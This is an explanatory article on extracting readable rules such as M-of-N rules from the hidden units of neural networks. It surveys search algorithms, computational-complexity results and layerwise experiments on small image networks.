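# Explaining hidden units by combinations of their inputs, and why this is hard in deep networks

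## What it means to explain a hidden unit by its inputs

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small computing units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record, and the last layer gives the output, such as a diagnosis. The units in between are called hidden units, or often neurons. For each input, every hidden unit takes a value, called its activation, which the next layer uses to compute its own values. Training adjusts the numbers that govern these calculations until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what each hidden unit will represent, so a trained network doesn't come with a description of what its units mean.

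Rule extraction is one attempt to supply such a list. A rule-extraction method takes a trained network and produces logical statements that people can read. Some methods work unit by unit, explaining each hidden unit by stating which combinations of its inputs switch it on, for example "on when at least two of these three inputs are on". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), dates the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Extracting rules is easy for one small unit but has turned out to be hard for deep networks, which have many hidden layers.

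### How a unit computes its activation

A hidden unit multiplies each input by a number, called that input's weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. An activation function turns this sum into the unit's value.

Take a unit with four inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The weights are 3, 3, 3 and −1, and the bias is −4.5. The total is

z = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 4.5

and the unit counts as on when z is above zero. The first three inputs have equal weights, so only the number of them that are on matters.

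| How many of inputs 1–3 are on | z with input 4 off | z with input 4 on | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −5.5 | off |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | off |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | on |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | on |

Four on-off inputs have 16 combinations, and the unit is on for 8 of them. Input 4 lowers the total by 1 but never moves it across zero. The unit is therefore on exactly when at least two of the first three inputs are on.

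Real activation functions don't always switch cleanly between off and on. The logistic function, common in the 1990s, squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and at z = 0.5 it gives 0.62, which is not clearly on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every unit in a trained network outputs a value near 0 or 1, and note that a small change to the function can enforce this. With a logistic curve five times as steep, the same z gives 0.92. (They subtract the bias where the formula above adds it, so the example's bias would be 4.5 in their notation.) The rectified linear unit or ReLU, now a standard choice, outputs z itself when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU version of the example unit would output 0.5 in one case and 4.5 in another, but an on-off rule would treat both as on.

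### From weights to a rule

Explaining the unit means replacing its arithmetic with a readable rule. Rules are built from literals. A literal is a yes-or-no statement about one variable, or the negation of that statement. For example, X₁ means "input 1 is on" and ¬X₁ means "input 1 is off". When activations cannot be negative, an input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, so it appears in a rule as X. An input with a negative weight can only help keep the unit off, so it appears as ¬X.

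An input that varies over a range needs a cut-off before a rule can use it, as in "input 3 is above 0.5". In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) choose the cut-off for a hidden unit that gives the most information about the network's final output on a set of test examples. They then choose the cut-off for each of its inputs that gives the most information about whether the hidden unit is on. The same input can therefore have different cut-offs in the rules for two neighbouring units.

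The example unit follows the rule 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N literals are true. When M equals N the rule is a plain "and", and when M is 1 it is a plain "or". The form suits neural networks because, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez observe, an M-of-N rule is itself a very simple unit, with equal weights and a threshold of M. Towell and Shavlik arrived at the form after noticing that an older algorithm repeatedly produced groups of "and" rules with a shared structure. In their example, four separate rules for one unit reduce to "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}". The example unit yields a rule of the same form if its fourth weight changes from −1 to −3, because input 4 can then cancel one of the others.

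One can also write an M-of-N rule out in full, as a list of alternatives, each a set of literals that must all hold. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. For the example it is

(X₁ and X₂) or (X₁ and X₃) or (X₂ and X₃).

This has six literals. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure a rule's complexity by this count, which is M times the number of ways to choose M literals out of N (here 2 × 3). To compare units with different numbers of inputs, they divide the logarithm of the count by the logarithm of the largest count possible for an M-of-N rule on those inputs. With four inputs the maximum is 12, so the example scores log 6 / log 12, or about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure only roughly reflects how hard a rule is to understand. For example, a 5-of-13 rule has 6,435 literals in DNF, but it can be stated briefly as "at least five of these thirteen".

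A short rule is of little use if it misdescribes the unit. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit agree. Accuracy instead compares predictions with the truth, so a rule can have perfect fidelity to a network that is often wrong. Candidate rules for the example unit compare as follows over all 16 input combinations.

| Rule | Literals when written out | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
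| X₁ | 1 | 75% |
| (X₁ and X₂) or (X₁ and X₃) | 4 | 87.5% |
| 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃} | 6 | 100% |
| A list of all 8 combinations that switch the unit on | 32 | 100% |

The last row is a lookup table. It is exact and explains nothing, since it only repeats the unit's behaviour case by case.

Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. If inputs 1 and 2 always go on and off together in the data, the one-literal rule X₁ agrees with the unit on every example, even though it fails on a quarter of all possible combinations. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a rule must hold for every input. The paper shows that checking problems of this kind become co-NP-hard for ReLU networks once the rules may use linear inequalities, which means that no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case.

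### Methods that use the inside of the network and methods that do not

By the mid-1990s there were enough techniques that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a taxonomy of them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, later described its purpose as systematic comparison. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues restate it, the taxonomy compares methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, the amount of computation they need, their dependence on a special network or training procedure, and their "translucency", meaning how far they use the inside of the network. Later surveys have mostly relied on this last criterion.

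A decompositional method explains each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines the explanations into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. In the example, it would use the four weights and the bias. A black-box method, called "pedagogical" in the rule-extraction literature, uses only the network's outputs. TREPAN, a well-known example from 1995, queries the trained network on chosen inputs and grows a decision tree that reproduces the outputs without referring to hidden units. Mixed, or "eclectic," methods examine hidden units but write their rules directly from inputs to outputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) describes one by Hruschka and Ebecken that clusters hidden units' activations and then derives rules from the relation between inputs and clusters.

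The borders between these categories are not sharp. Validity interval analysis pushes ranges of values through a network to check whether a proposed rule is consistent with it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as a mixed method, while Hailesilassie classifies it as a black-box method. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, drop the middle category and count any method that inspects internal parameters as decompositional. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods they survey are black-box. The rest count as decompositional, though many of them never assign a meaning to a hidden unit, and some apply to models that have no hidden units, such as ensembles of decision trees. The two main terms remain in use. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling networks for small devices, divides earlier work into pedagogical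 and decompositional methods.

The 2023 review covers 89 papers and 81 distinct methods, of which 78 explain a network's behaviour as a whole and 3 explain single decisions. Most of the methods were built for networks with at most three hidden layers. Seven years earlier, Hailesilassie listed 14 algorithms in a table, and only one, DeepRED, was designed for deep networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that newer decompositional methods still typically scale only to very small networks.

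El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are the best fit for deep networks. They judge methods by whether they work on any architecture, make no demands on training, give correct rules, and state those rules in an expressive and compact language. Black-box methods meet the first two criteria by construction, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues concede that these methods only approximate the network and may give an incomplete or inaccurate account of it. They have a more fundamental objection to the decompositional approach, which assumes that each hidden unit behaves like a yes-or-no variable and matches some meaningful concept. Networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts.

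### Three difficulties under one name

Authors who blame "high dimensionality" for the difficulty of explaining hidden units in deep networks can mean different problems, and a network may have one without the others.

Fan-in is the number of inputs that feed directly into one unit. The example has a fan-in of 4, which gives 16 input combinations, but a unit with 30 on-off inputs has more than a billion. This difficulty would arise even in a network with only one unit.

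A network can also have many units and layers. Every unit then needs its own rule, and the literals in a deep unit's rule refer to other hidden units, which need rules too. If each literal in the six-literal rule above stood for a hidden unit with its own six-literal rule, the full statement would have 36 literals before any simplification. Small fan-in does not prevent this growth. Odense and d'Avila Garcez expect such a hierarchy to quickly become too complex for people to understand unless every rule in it is extremely simple.

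The input space can be very large even when each unit has few inputs. One of the networks that Odense and d'Avila Garcez study takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. A unit in its first hidden layer receives only a 5 × 5 patch, so its fan-in is 25. Even if every pixel is just black or white, there are roughly 10²³⁶ possible images, and a test set can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The individual inputs also mean little to a reader. "Pixel 212 is bright" is a valid literal, but it doesn't describe anything a person would recognise in a picture.

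Whether a unit can be explained depends on more than the number of parameters (weights and biases). Odense and d'Avila Garcez often reached over 99% accuracy for units in the final layer of image networks with rules that used as few as 3 of 128 inputs, but in internal layers they often found no satisfactory rule. Even in the four-input example, changing one weight from −1 to −3 doubles the exact rule from 6 literals to 12 without adding a parameter.

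### What a black-box explanation leaves out

Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when at least two of three inputs are on. The first has a single hidden unit like the example, and its output copies that unit. The second has three hidden units, one for each pair of inputs, and its output is "yes" when any of them is on. A black-box method returns the same correct rule for both networks, but rules for the hidden units show that they compute the answer differently. This difference matters if a hidden unit is deleted. The first network can no longer do the task, while the second fails only when the deleted unit's pair is on and the third input is off.

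Odense and d'Avila Garcez grant that input-output explanations may be enough for transparency. They argue for going further because the internal rules can show what kinds of knowledge a network has acquired and how it uses that knowledge, which can expose faults in the model or its training.

How much the internal rules explain depends on what their literals refer to. Towell and Shavlik had a favourable case because they built their networks from existing rules about molecular biology, so many hidden units started out with names. They assumed that training would preserve those meanings, and found that it usually did, though they cite earlier researchers who doubted that this holds in general. In a network trained from scratch, the hidden units have no such names. The rule for one of them may be exact and short, but if it is stated in terms of pixels or other unexplained units, the reader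 learns when the unit is on and very little about what it represents.

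## Finding the input combinations that switch on one unit

A decompositional method must find a rule for a unit before anyone can work out what the rule's literals refer to. If units are always clearly on or off, as Towell and Shavlik assume, each incoming link carries either its full weight or nothing. The method then only has to find sets of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, whatever the other inputs do. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods that search for these sets directly "subset-type" algorithms.

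### The search step by step

To test a set of literals, we assume they are all true and every other input takes its least helpful value, which is off for a positive weight and on for a negative one. The set guarantees activation if the weighted inputs still add up to more than the unit's threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. The earlier unit with weights 3, 3, 3 and −1 and a bias of −4.5 has a threshold of 4.5. A breadth-first search, which tries short sets before long ones, proceeds as follows for this unit.

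1. Sets of one literal. X₁ alone gives 3 − 1 = 2 in the worst case, which is too little. The same goes for X₂ and X₃, and ¬X₄ alone gives 0.
2. Sets of two. X₁ and X₂ give 6 − 1 = 5, which is enough, and so do the other two pairs drawn from the first three inputs. A pair that includes ¬X₄ gives only 3.
3. Sets of three and four. All five of these pass.
4. Redundant rules. Each of those five sets contains a pair that already passed, so the search deletes them.

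The search has tested 15 sets, found 8 that work and kept 3. These are the three alternatives in the unit's DNF.

The KT algorithm belongs to this family. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) tests it on wind-shear detection with infrared sensors. The algorithm handles networks with one or several layers and produces both confirming rules and "disconfirming" rules, which give conditions under which the conclusion fails. For the example unit, "¬X₁ and ¬X₂" is a disconfirming rule because the remaining inputs can contribute at most 3.

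### How fast the search grows

A unit with k on-off inputs has 2ᵏ possible input combinations, so each additional input doubles the work of an exhaustive search. Searching for M-of-N rules directly does not help by itself, because there are even more of them. Alexander and Mozer (1994) count the possible rules in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. Writing an M-of-N rule means choosing N of the k inputs, deciding whether to negate each one (2ᴺ ways), and picking M between 1 and N. Summing over N gives 2k·3ᵏ⁻¹ possible rules.

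The signs of the weights already settle which literals to negate, so the factor 2ᴺ disappears and k·2ᵏ⁻¹ rules remain.

| Inputs | Sets of inputs | M-of-N rules, any signs | M-of-N rules, signs taken from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 216 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 393,660 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 46,490,458,680 | 10,485,760 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁶³ | 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The length of an explanation doesn't determine how long it takes to find. If a unit switches on only when all of its 30 inputs are on, a single "and" rule with 30 literals explains it completely, but a breadth-first search tests more than a billion sets before it reaches that rule. A search that started from the full set and worked down to smaller sets would find it immediately.

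A unit with 128 equal weights may need at least 65 of its inputs on. The rule 65-of-128 can be read from the weights without searching, but its DNF has about 2.4 × 10³⁷ alternatives of 65 literals each. None is redundant, because each is the only one that covers the input pattern in which exactly its 65 inputs are on. Improving a search that lists "and" rules cannot help, because the list itself is too long to write, so a more compact kind of rule is needed.

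### Capping the search

The simplest way to shorten the search is to limit the number of literals in a rule, as Saito and Nakano did in a subset-type method for medical diagnosis published in 1988. With 128 inputs and a limit of three literals, there are only 349,632 sets to test. This works only if short sets are enough to switch the unit on, so for the 65-of-128 unit, any limit below 65 yields no rules.

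Towell and Shavlik object that a ceiling suited to one problem may be wrong for another. In one of their DNA tasks, the lowest ceiling they considered safe could have required testing more than 100,000 sets. Their program, Subset, limits the number of rules instead. It first searches for up to a fixed number of subsets of the positive weights that sum to more than the threshold. For each of these, it then searches for minimal subsets of the negative weights that are large enough to cancel the amount above the threshold.

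Suppose the fourth weight in the example is −3 instead of −1. Inputs 1 and 2 add up to 6, a surplus of 1.5, which input 4 can cancel, so the rule becomes "X₁ and X₂, unless X₄". All three positive inputs add up to 9, a surplus of 4.5, which input 4 cannot cancel, so this rule needs no exception. If the program keeps at most p positive subsets and q exceptions for each, a unit can have up to p(1 + q) rules. Towell and Shavlik's settings produced about 300 rules for each of two DNA tasks, and they note that a more accurate copy of the network would generally need many more rules.

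According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, other subset-type methods test only combinations that occur in the dataset. This keeps the number of candidates below the number of examples multiplied by the number of ways to shorten each one, but the resulting rules have no support outside the data.

### Grouping similar weights

MofN, Towell and Shavlik's alternative to Subset, aims to produce a shorter set of rules and to reduce the computation needed to find them. Its six-step procedure groups inputs with similar weights and treats them as interchangeable, so only the number of active inputs in each group matters.

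1. Cluster the weights of each unit by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, and stop when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit is on, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain only the biases, using a steeper activation function so that units behave more like switches.
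5. Write each unit as a weighted rule, which holds when the weighted count of true literals exceeds the threshold.
6. Where possible, turn the weighted rule into plain M-of-N rules.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply this method to a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three inputs have weights averaging 6.1, and the other four have weights averaging 1.1. The four low-weight inputs contribute at most 4.4. Adding one high-weight input brings the total to 10.5, which is below the threshold, but two high-weight inputs reach 12.2 on their own. The low-weight inputs therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and the rule is "at least two of the three high-weight inputs".

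The example also shows why a larger fan-in causes problems. If the unit had a fifth light input, one heavy input and all five light ones would reach 11.6, enough to switch the unit on, so removing the light group could change its state. The procedure would then test the group on the training examples by setting its contribution to zero, and would drop the group if the unit's state stayed the same on every example. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the disagreement between extracted rules and networks to the combined effect of many low-weight links that the rules leave out.

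Step 6 can turn one weighted rule into several plain ones. In one illustration, a unit is on when 5.1 times the number of true literals among {B, C, D, E} plus 3.5 times the number among {X, Y, Z} exceeds 10. The unit is therefore on when at least two literals in the first group are true, when at least one in the first group and two in the second are true, or when all three in the second are true. If a rewrite needs more than five rules, the procedure keeps the weighted form.

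Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas Subset's grows exponentially. They cannot give an exact figure for MofN because the retraining in step 4 has no fixed length. This retraining takes less work than the original training, since the earlier steps usually leave less than a tenth of the links and only the biases change.

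The saving depends on weights that fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik's networks start with such groups, since links for the dependencies in the original rules have large weights and all other links have small ones. Training leaves the weights in loose clusters. In their earlier paper, they restrict MofN to such networks and say that randomly configured ones violate its assumptions. They suggest that training methods that push weights into clusters could widen its use. Alexander and Mozer add that MofN needs a lot of computation and a fixed set of training examples, and that its output is often still an inequality with numerical weights. One rule they quote has seven weighted terms. They still expect MofN to be more accurate than their own method.

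### Matching templates to the weights

Alexander and Mozer compare the unit's weights with a template for each candidate M-of-N rule. The template is the list of weights a unit would have if it computed the rule exactly. Each plain literal has weight p, each negated literal has weight −p, and every input outside the rule has weight 0. With inputs of 0 and 1, the bias is p times (0.5 + the number of negated literals − M). A formula gives the p that brings each template closest to the unit's weights, and the method returns the rule whose template is closest.

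For the example unit, the template for 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃} has weights p, p, p and 0 and a bias of −1.5p. At p = 3 it matches the unit's bias and every weight except the fourth. Alexander and Mozer define the extraction error as the squared distance between template and weights, divided by the squared length of the weight vector. The error here is about 2%. The template for 3-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃, ¬X₄} has an error of about 7% at its best fit, p = 2.68. The nearest template is therefore 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}, which is the exact rule for this unit.

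Alexander and Mozer code the inputs as −1 and +1 to avoid fitting billions of templates, which would be no improvement on testing billions of sets. The template's bias then depends only on M and N, not on which literals are negated, so the best candidate for any given M and N uses the N largest weights. The sign of the real bias rules out nearly half of the remaining pairs of M and N. For 10 inputs, the number of templates drops from 393,660 to 30, and for 20 inputs, from over 46 billion to 110. The shortcut does not work with inputs of 0 and 1, which need many more templates.

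The template whose weights are closest to a unit's may not behave the same way as the unit. If the example's fourth weight were −1.45, the unit would still follow 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}, though only just, but the nearest template would be 3-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃, ¬X₄}, which is wrong on 3 of the 16 input combinations. Alexander and Mozer offer two rough warnings of a bad match, a large extraction error and a small p. When p is small, the unit's outputs lie in the middle range of the activation function, so the unit doesn't switch cleanly on and off as the method assumes.

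They tested the method on several small networks. One network learned a standard puzzle, which was to decide whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. According to the extracted rules, one of its two hidden units detected "at least two", the other detected "at least three", and the output required the first unit to be on and the second to be off. Both the rules and the network classified all 432 test cases correctly. On data about congressional votes (16 inputs) and breast cancer (81 inputs), the rules came within a percentage point of the networks' test accuracy. On a DNA task with 228 inputs, a single rule scored 87.6%, compared with 94.2% for the network.

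### Ordering the inputs by weight

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also rank inputs by the size of their weights, but judge each candidate rule by how well it reproduces the unit's behaviour on examples. For each N, their search considers only the N literals with the largest weights. Trying every M for every N gives n(n + 1)/2 rules for a unit with n inputs, excluding rules that are always true or always false. A unit with 128 inputs has 8,256 candidates, few enough to score every one on a large set of examples, and the scoring can run in parallel. Their experiments on deep image networks used this reduced search.

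Odense and d'Avila Garcez state that the ordering is certain to include the best M-of-N rule when the inputs can take every combination of values. The intuition is that, over all combinations, an input with a larger weight decides the unit's state at least as often as one with a smaller weight, so skipping it does not improve the rule. The guarantee does not hold when inputs are correlated.

For example, suppose a unit has inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃ with weights 3, 2 and 2, and a threshold of 3.5. If all eight input combinations occur, the exact rule is 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}. But if X₂ and X₃ always agree in the data, the one-literal rule X₂ is also exact, because the unit receives at least 4 when both are on and at most 3 when both are off. The ordered search never tries this rule, because X₁ has a larger weight and must come first. The only exact rule it can find is 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}, which has three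 literals, or six when written in DNF.

Such correlation is common in deep networks. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and the units in a hidden layer all compute their activations from the same layer below. For most hidden units the ordering is therefore a heuristic, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge, and a long or inaccurate rule may be partly due to the search rather than to the unit alone.

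### Which problems are provably hard

Complexity theory can show whether a better algorithm could avoid this computation. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) was an early application of the theory to rule extraction. More recent theorems address several different questions, and the answers differ sharply between one unit and a whole network.

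*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares a single unit with a step output (a perceptron) to networks of ReLU units, all with on-off inputs and a yes-or-no output. A "sufficient reason" for a decision is a part of the given input that guarantees the same output however the rest changes. Subset looks for sets of this kind. "Polynomial" in the table means that there is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

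| Question about a given classifier | One unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse this decision? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of input values a sufficient reason? | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Does this decision have a sufficient reason of at most k inputs? | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs held fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

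No one knows a fast general algorithm for any of the problems labeled "complete", and most theorists believe none exists. Every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The same is true of "no" answers to co-NP problems, where the proof might be a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem, and theorists believe it is harder still.

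For one unit, a shortest sufficient reason for a single decision is easy to find. We start from the worst case, in which every input takes its least helpful value, and then fix the inputs that favour the decision, in order of weight, until the result is certain. If inputs 1, 2 and 4 of the original example unit are on, the worst case is z = −5.5. Fixing input 1 raises z to −2.5, and fixing input 2 raises it to 0.5, so "X₁ and X₂" is a shortest sufficient reason. The 65-of-128 unit still has a huge DNF because it has far too many sufficient reasons to list, even though each one is easy to find.

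The fidelity of the trivial rule "always on", measured over all input combinations, is the share of combinations that switch the unit on. Computing that share exactly means counting those combinations, which is #P-hard even for one unit if its weights can be arbitrary. In practice a random sample of input combinations gives a good estimate, so this obstacle matters less than the others.

Checking a rule extracted from a ReLU network is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that the problem is co-NP-complete even when the rule's conditions are plain ranges such as "input 3 is between 0 and 1", and M-of-N rules are in the same complexity class. The result also holds for networks with on-off units and weights of −1, 0 or 1. It applies to whole networks and doesn't imply that a single unit's rule is hard to check. For one unit, testing an "and" rule takes a single worst-case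 sum.

The same paper also proves that if a finite set of consistent range, linear-inequality or M-of-N rules determines a ReLU network's output exactly for every input, that output must be constant. The proof shows that slightly changing the output within a small region where it varies gives a different network that obeys all the same rules. The theorem applies to exact numerical outputs, not to yes-or-no decisions.

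The newest of these results, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), concern which units inside a network account for its behaviour. A "sufficient circuit" is a set of connected units that reproduces the network's output with the rest of the network removed. Finding one with at most a given number of units is NP-hard, even when it only has to work for a single input. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, although Barceló and colleagues had found that some questions about inputs get harder with depth. For many of the circuit questions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that reliably get close to the best answer.

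These theorems describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze than the networks constructed in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that too little is known about real interpretability problems to justify milder assumptions. They also identify weaker problems that have efficient algorithms. One is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one unit that is known to break the circuit if removed, though other units may be superfluous.

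## Trading rule length against accuracy, layer by layer

When an exact rule for a unit is too long to read, a shorter rule that is sometimes wrong may still be useful, depending on how much accuracy it loses. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured this loss at different rule lengths in every layer of several small image networks, in a 2019 workshop study. Odense's doctoral thesis, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (2019), describes the same experiments at greater length and adds further networks.

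### Turning activations into literals

Odense and d'Avila Garcez turn a range of activations into a literal by choosing the cut-off with the highest information gain. Information gain is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when two labels are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. The information gain of a cut-off is the average drop in entropy once we know which side of it the activation lies on.

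Suppose a network labels four pictures shoe, shoe, bag and bag, and a hidden unit's activations on them are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The literal "activation is at least 0.5" separates the shoes from the bags, so it has an information gain of 1 bit. The literal "activation is at least 0.2" leaves one shoe among the bags and gains only 0.31 bits, so the method would choose 0.5.

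The labels are the network's own predictions, right or wrong. For the unit's inputs, the unit's own literal replaces these labels.

Convolutional layers, common in image networks, group their units into feature maps. All units in a map have the same weights, but each takes its input from a different patch of the image. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, a map in the first layer can have 784 units. The method explains only the unit in each map whose literal has the highest information gain, so each map gets one rule.

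### Scoring a rule

The error E(R) of a rule R is the share of sampled inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, or 1 minus fidelity. Wrong predictions of "on" and wrong predictions of "off" both count. Odense points out that a one-way rule ("if these literals hold, the unit is on") would never be wrong if its condition never held, so his rules must also predict "off" whenever the condition fails. The rules in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* are one-way, so that paper treats checking whether a set of rules determines the output for every input as a separate problem.

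The complexity C(R) is the measure from the first section, the logarithm of the rule's length in DNF divided by the logarithm of the longest possible length. The search returns the rule with the lowest loss

L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R),

where β sets the price of complexity. At β = 0 the most accurate rule wins, however long it is. At a high enough β, the winner is a single literal or one of the trivial rules "always on" and "always off". Repeating the search with different values of β traces a curve of error against complexity. Odense notes that a sharp bend in this curve suggests a natural stopping point, while a straight line offers none, because a little more length always buys a little more accuracy.

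### A unit with 25 inputs

Odense and d'Avila Garcez demonstrate the method on a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The unit they explain is in the first hidden layer and takes a patch of 5 × 5 pixels as input. With 25 inputs, the longest possible M-of-N rule is 13-of-25, which has 13 × 5,200,300 = 67,603,900 literals when written out. The search found three rules as β increased. The longest of these is a 5-of-13 rule, whose complexity is log 6,435 / log 67,603,900, or about 0.49.

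| Rule | Literals in DNF | Complexity | Error as printed | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025% | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043% | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

The loss columns, with the lowest value in bold, treat the printed errors as fractions, so 0.025 means 2.5%. The percent signs printed with the errors are almost certainly a mistake, because Odense equates an error of 0.061 for a similar unit with 93.9% accuracy. The same mistake seems to affect the error reported for the final layer of a digit-reading network. The text of both works gives an average error of "0.013%" at a complexity of 0.087, but their results table shows that even the most accurate rules for that layer are wrong 0.4% of the time. Rules of complexity 0.06 are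 wrong 1.3% of the time, which is 0.013 as a fraction.

Read this way, cutting the rule from 6,435 literals to the 12 of the 3-of-4 rule raises the error from 2.5% to 4.3%, and cutting it to one literal raises the error to 13%. The 3-of-4 rule is the best choice for any β between about 0.05 and 0.63. In Odense's own example, the error also rises most when the rule is cut to one literal. The 3-of-6, 2-of-4 and 2-of-3 rules have errors of 6.1%, 7.7% and 10%, and the single-literal rule has an error of 33%.

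These rules copy their units well, but the literal they copy may matter little to the network. The 25-input unit's literal has an information gain of 0.015. If this is measured in bits, it is less than 0.5% of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common classes. The other 783 units in the feature map scored no higher.

### How close the search comes to the best rules

A poor rule can mean that no good rule exists or that the search failed to find one. To distinguish these cases, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues that finds a provably optimal list of if-then rules for given settings. The settings limit the number of literals in a condition, require each condition to cover a minimum share of the examples, and penalise complexity.

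They ran both methods on two networks. One rates used cars and has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The other predicts where proteins are located in the bacterium *E. coli* and has one hidden layer of 100 units. Each cell in the table below gives complexity, then fidelity.

| Layer | CORELS | M-of-N search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1, longer rules | 0.124, 93.4% | 0.131, 90.3% |
| Cars, layer 1, shorter rules | 0.040, 87.3% | 0.031, 85.4% |
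| Cars, layer 2, longer rules | 0.079, 99.42% | 0.069, 98.6% |
| Cars, layer 2, shorter rules | 0.053, 99.05% | 0.057, 98.4% |
| *E. coli*, longer rules | 0.287, 92.6% | 0.189, 90.2% |
| *E. coli*, shorter rules | 0.165, 91.6% | 0.132, 89.4% |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez call their rules only marginally worse, and the gap is never more than 3.1 percentage points. The gap looks larger if we compare error rates. The longer rules for the cars network's second layer disagree with the unit 1.4% of the time, more than twice as often as the CORELS rules.

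In one of these runs, CORELS took half an hour and the M-of-N search took one second. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA network with 25 hidden units, while the M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds with 89% fidelity. The comparison therefore covers only networks much smaller than the ones the study set out to explain, and the M-of-N search may fall further short of the optimum on the larger ones.

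### Three networks that read digits

In the main experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks with the same layout on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 feature maps and 3 × 3 windows, followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. The output layer uses softmax to convert its weighted sums into probabilities.

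One network used ReLU in its convolutional layers. Another used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps values to between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the first three layers of the third network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained the output layer separately. They tested rules on 5,000 images and always gave each layer the real activations from the layer below, so mistakes in one layer's rules could not carry over to the next.

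In the ReLU and tanh networks, the third layer was the hardest to explain. Its rules had a higher minimum error than those of the first two layers, and making them longer did not remove this error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered only the final layer's rules both accurate and understandable. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to explain, with errors rising significantly only when average complexity fell below 0.08.

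Replacing ReLU with tanh left the minimum errors about the same but allowed much shorter rules in the first three layers before accuracy fell. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that tanh units have fewer marginally relevant inputs because the function flattens out at both ends. This could help explain the third layer, which has a linear activation function in both networks but takes its inputs from tanh units in one of them. It explains the first layer less well, because both networks take the same pixels as input. Tanh also preserves order, so a cut-off on a unit's output is equivalent to one on its weighted sum. Any advantage in the first layer must therefore come from different trained weights or different cut-offs.

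All three networks are small. They have only three hidden layers and, if each pooling step halves the image's height and width, between about 28,000 and 53,000 parameters. The results are evidence that rule extraction is already difficult at this scale, but they do not show how the difficulty grows in larger networks.

### Many weak inputs

Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute the third layer's errors mainly to its many inputs. Most of these seem too unimportant individually to include in a rule, but together they change the unit's state often enough to cause errors. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik had blamed a similar build-up of low-weight links.

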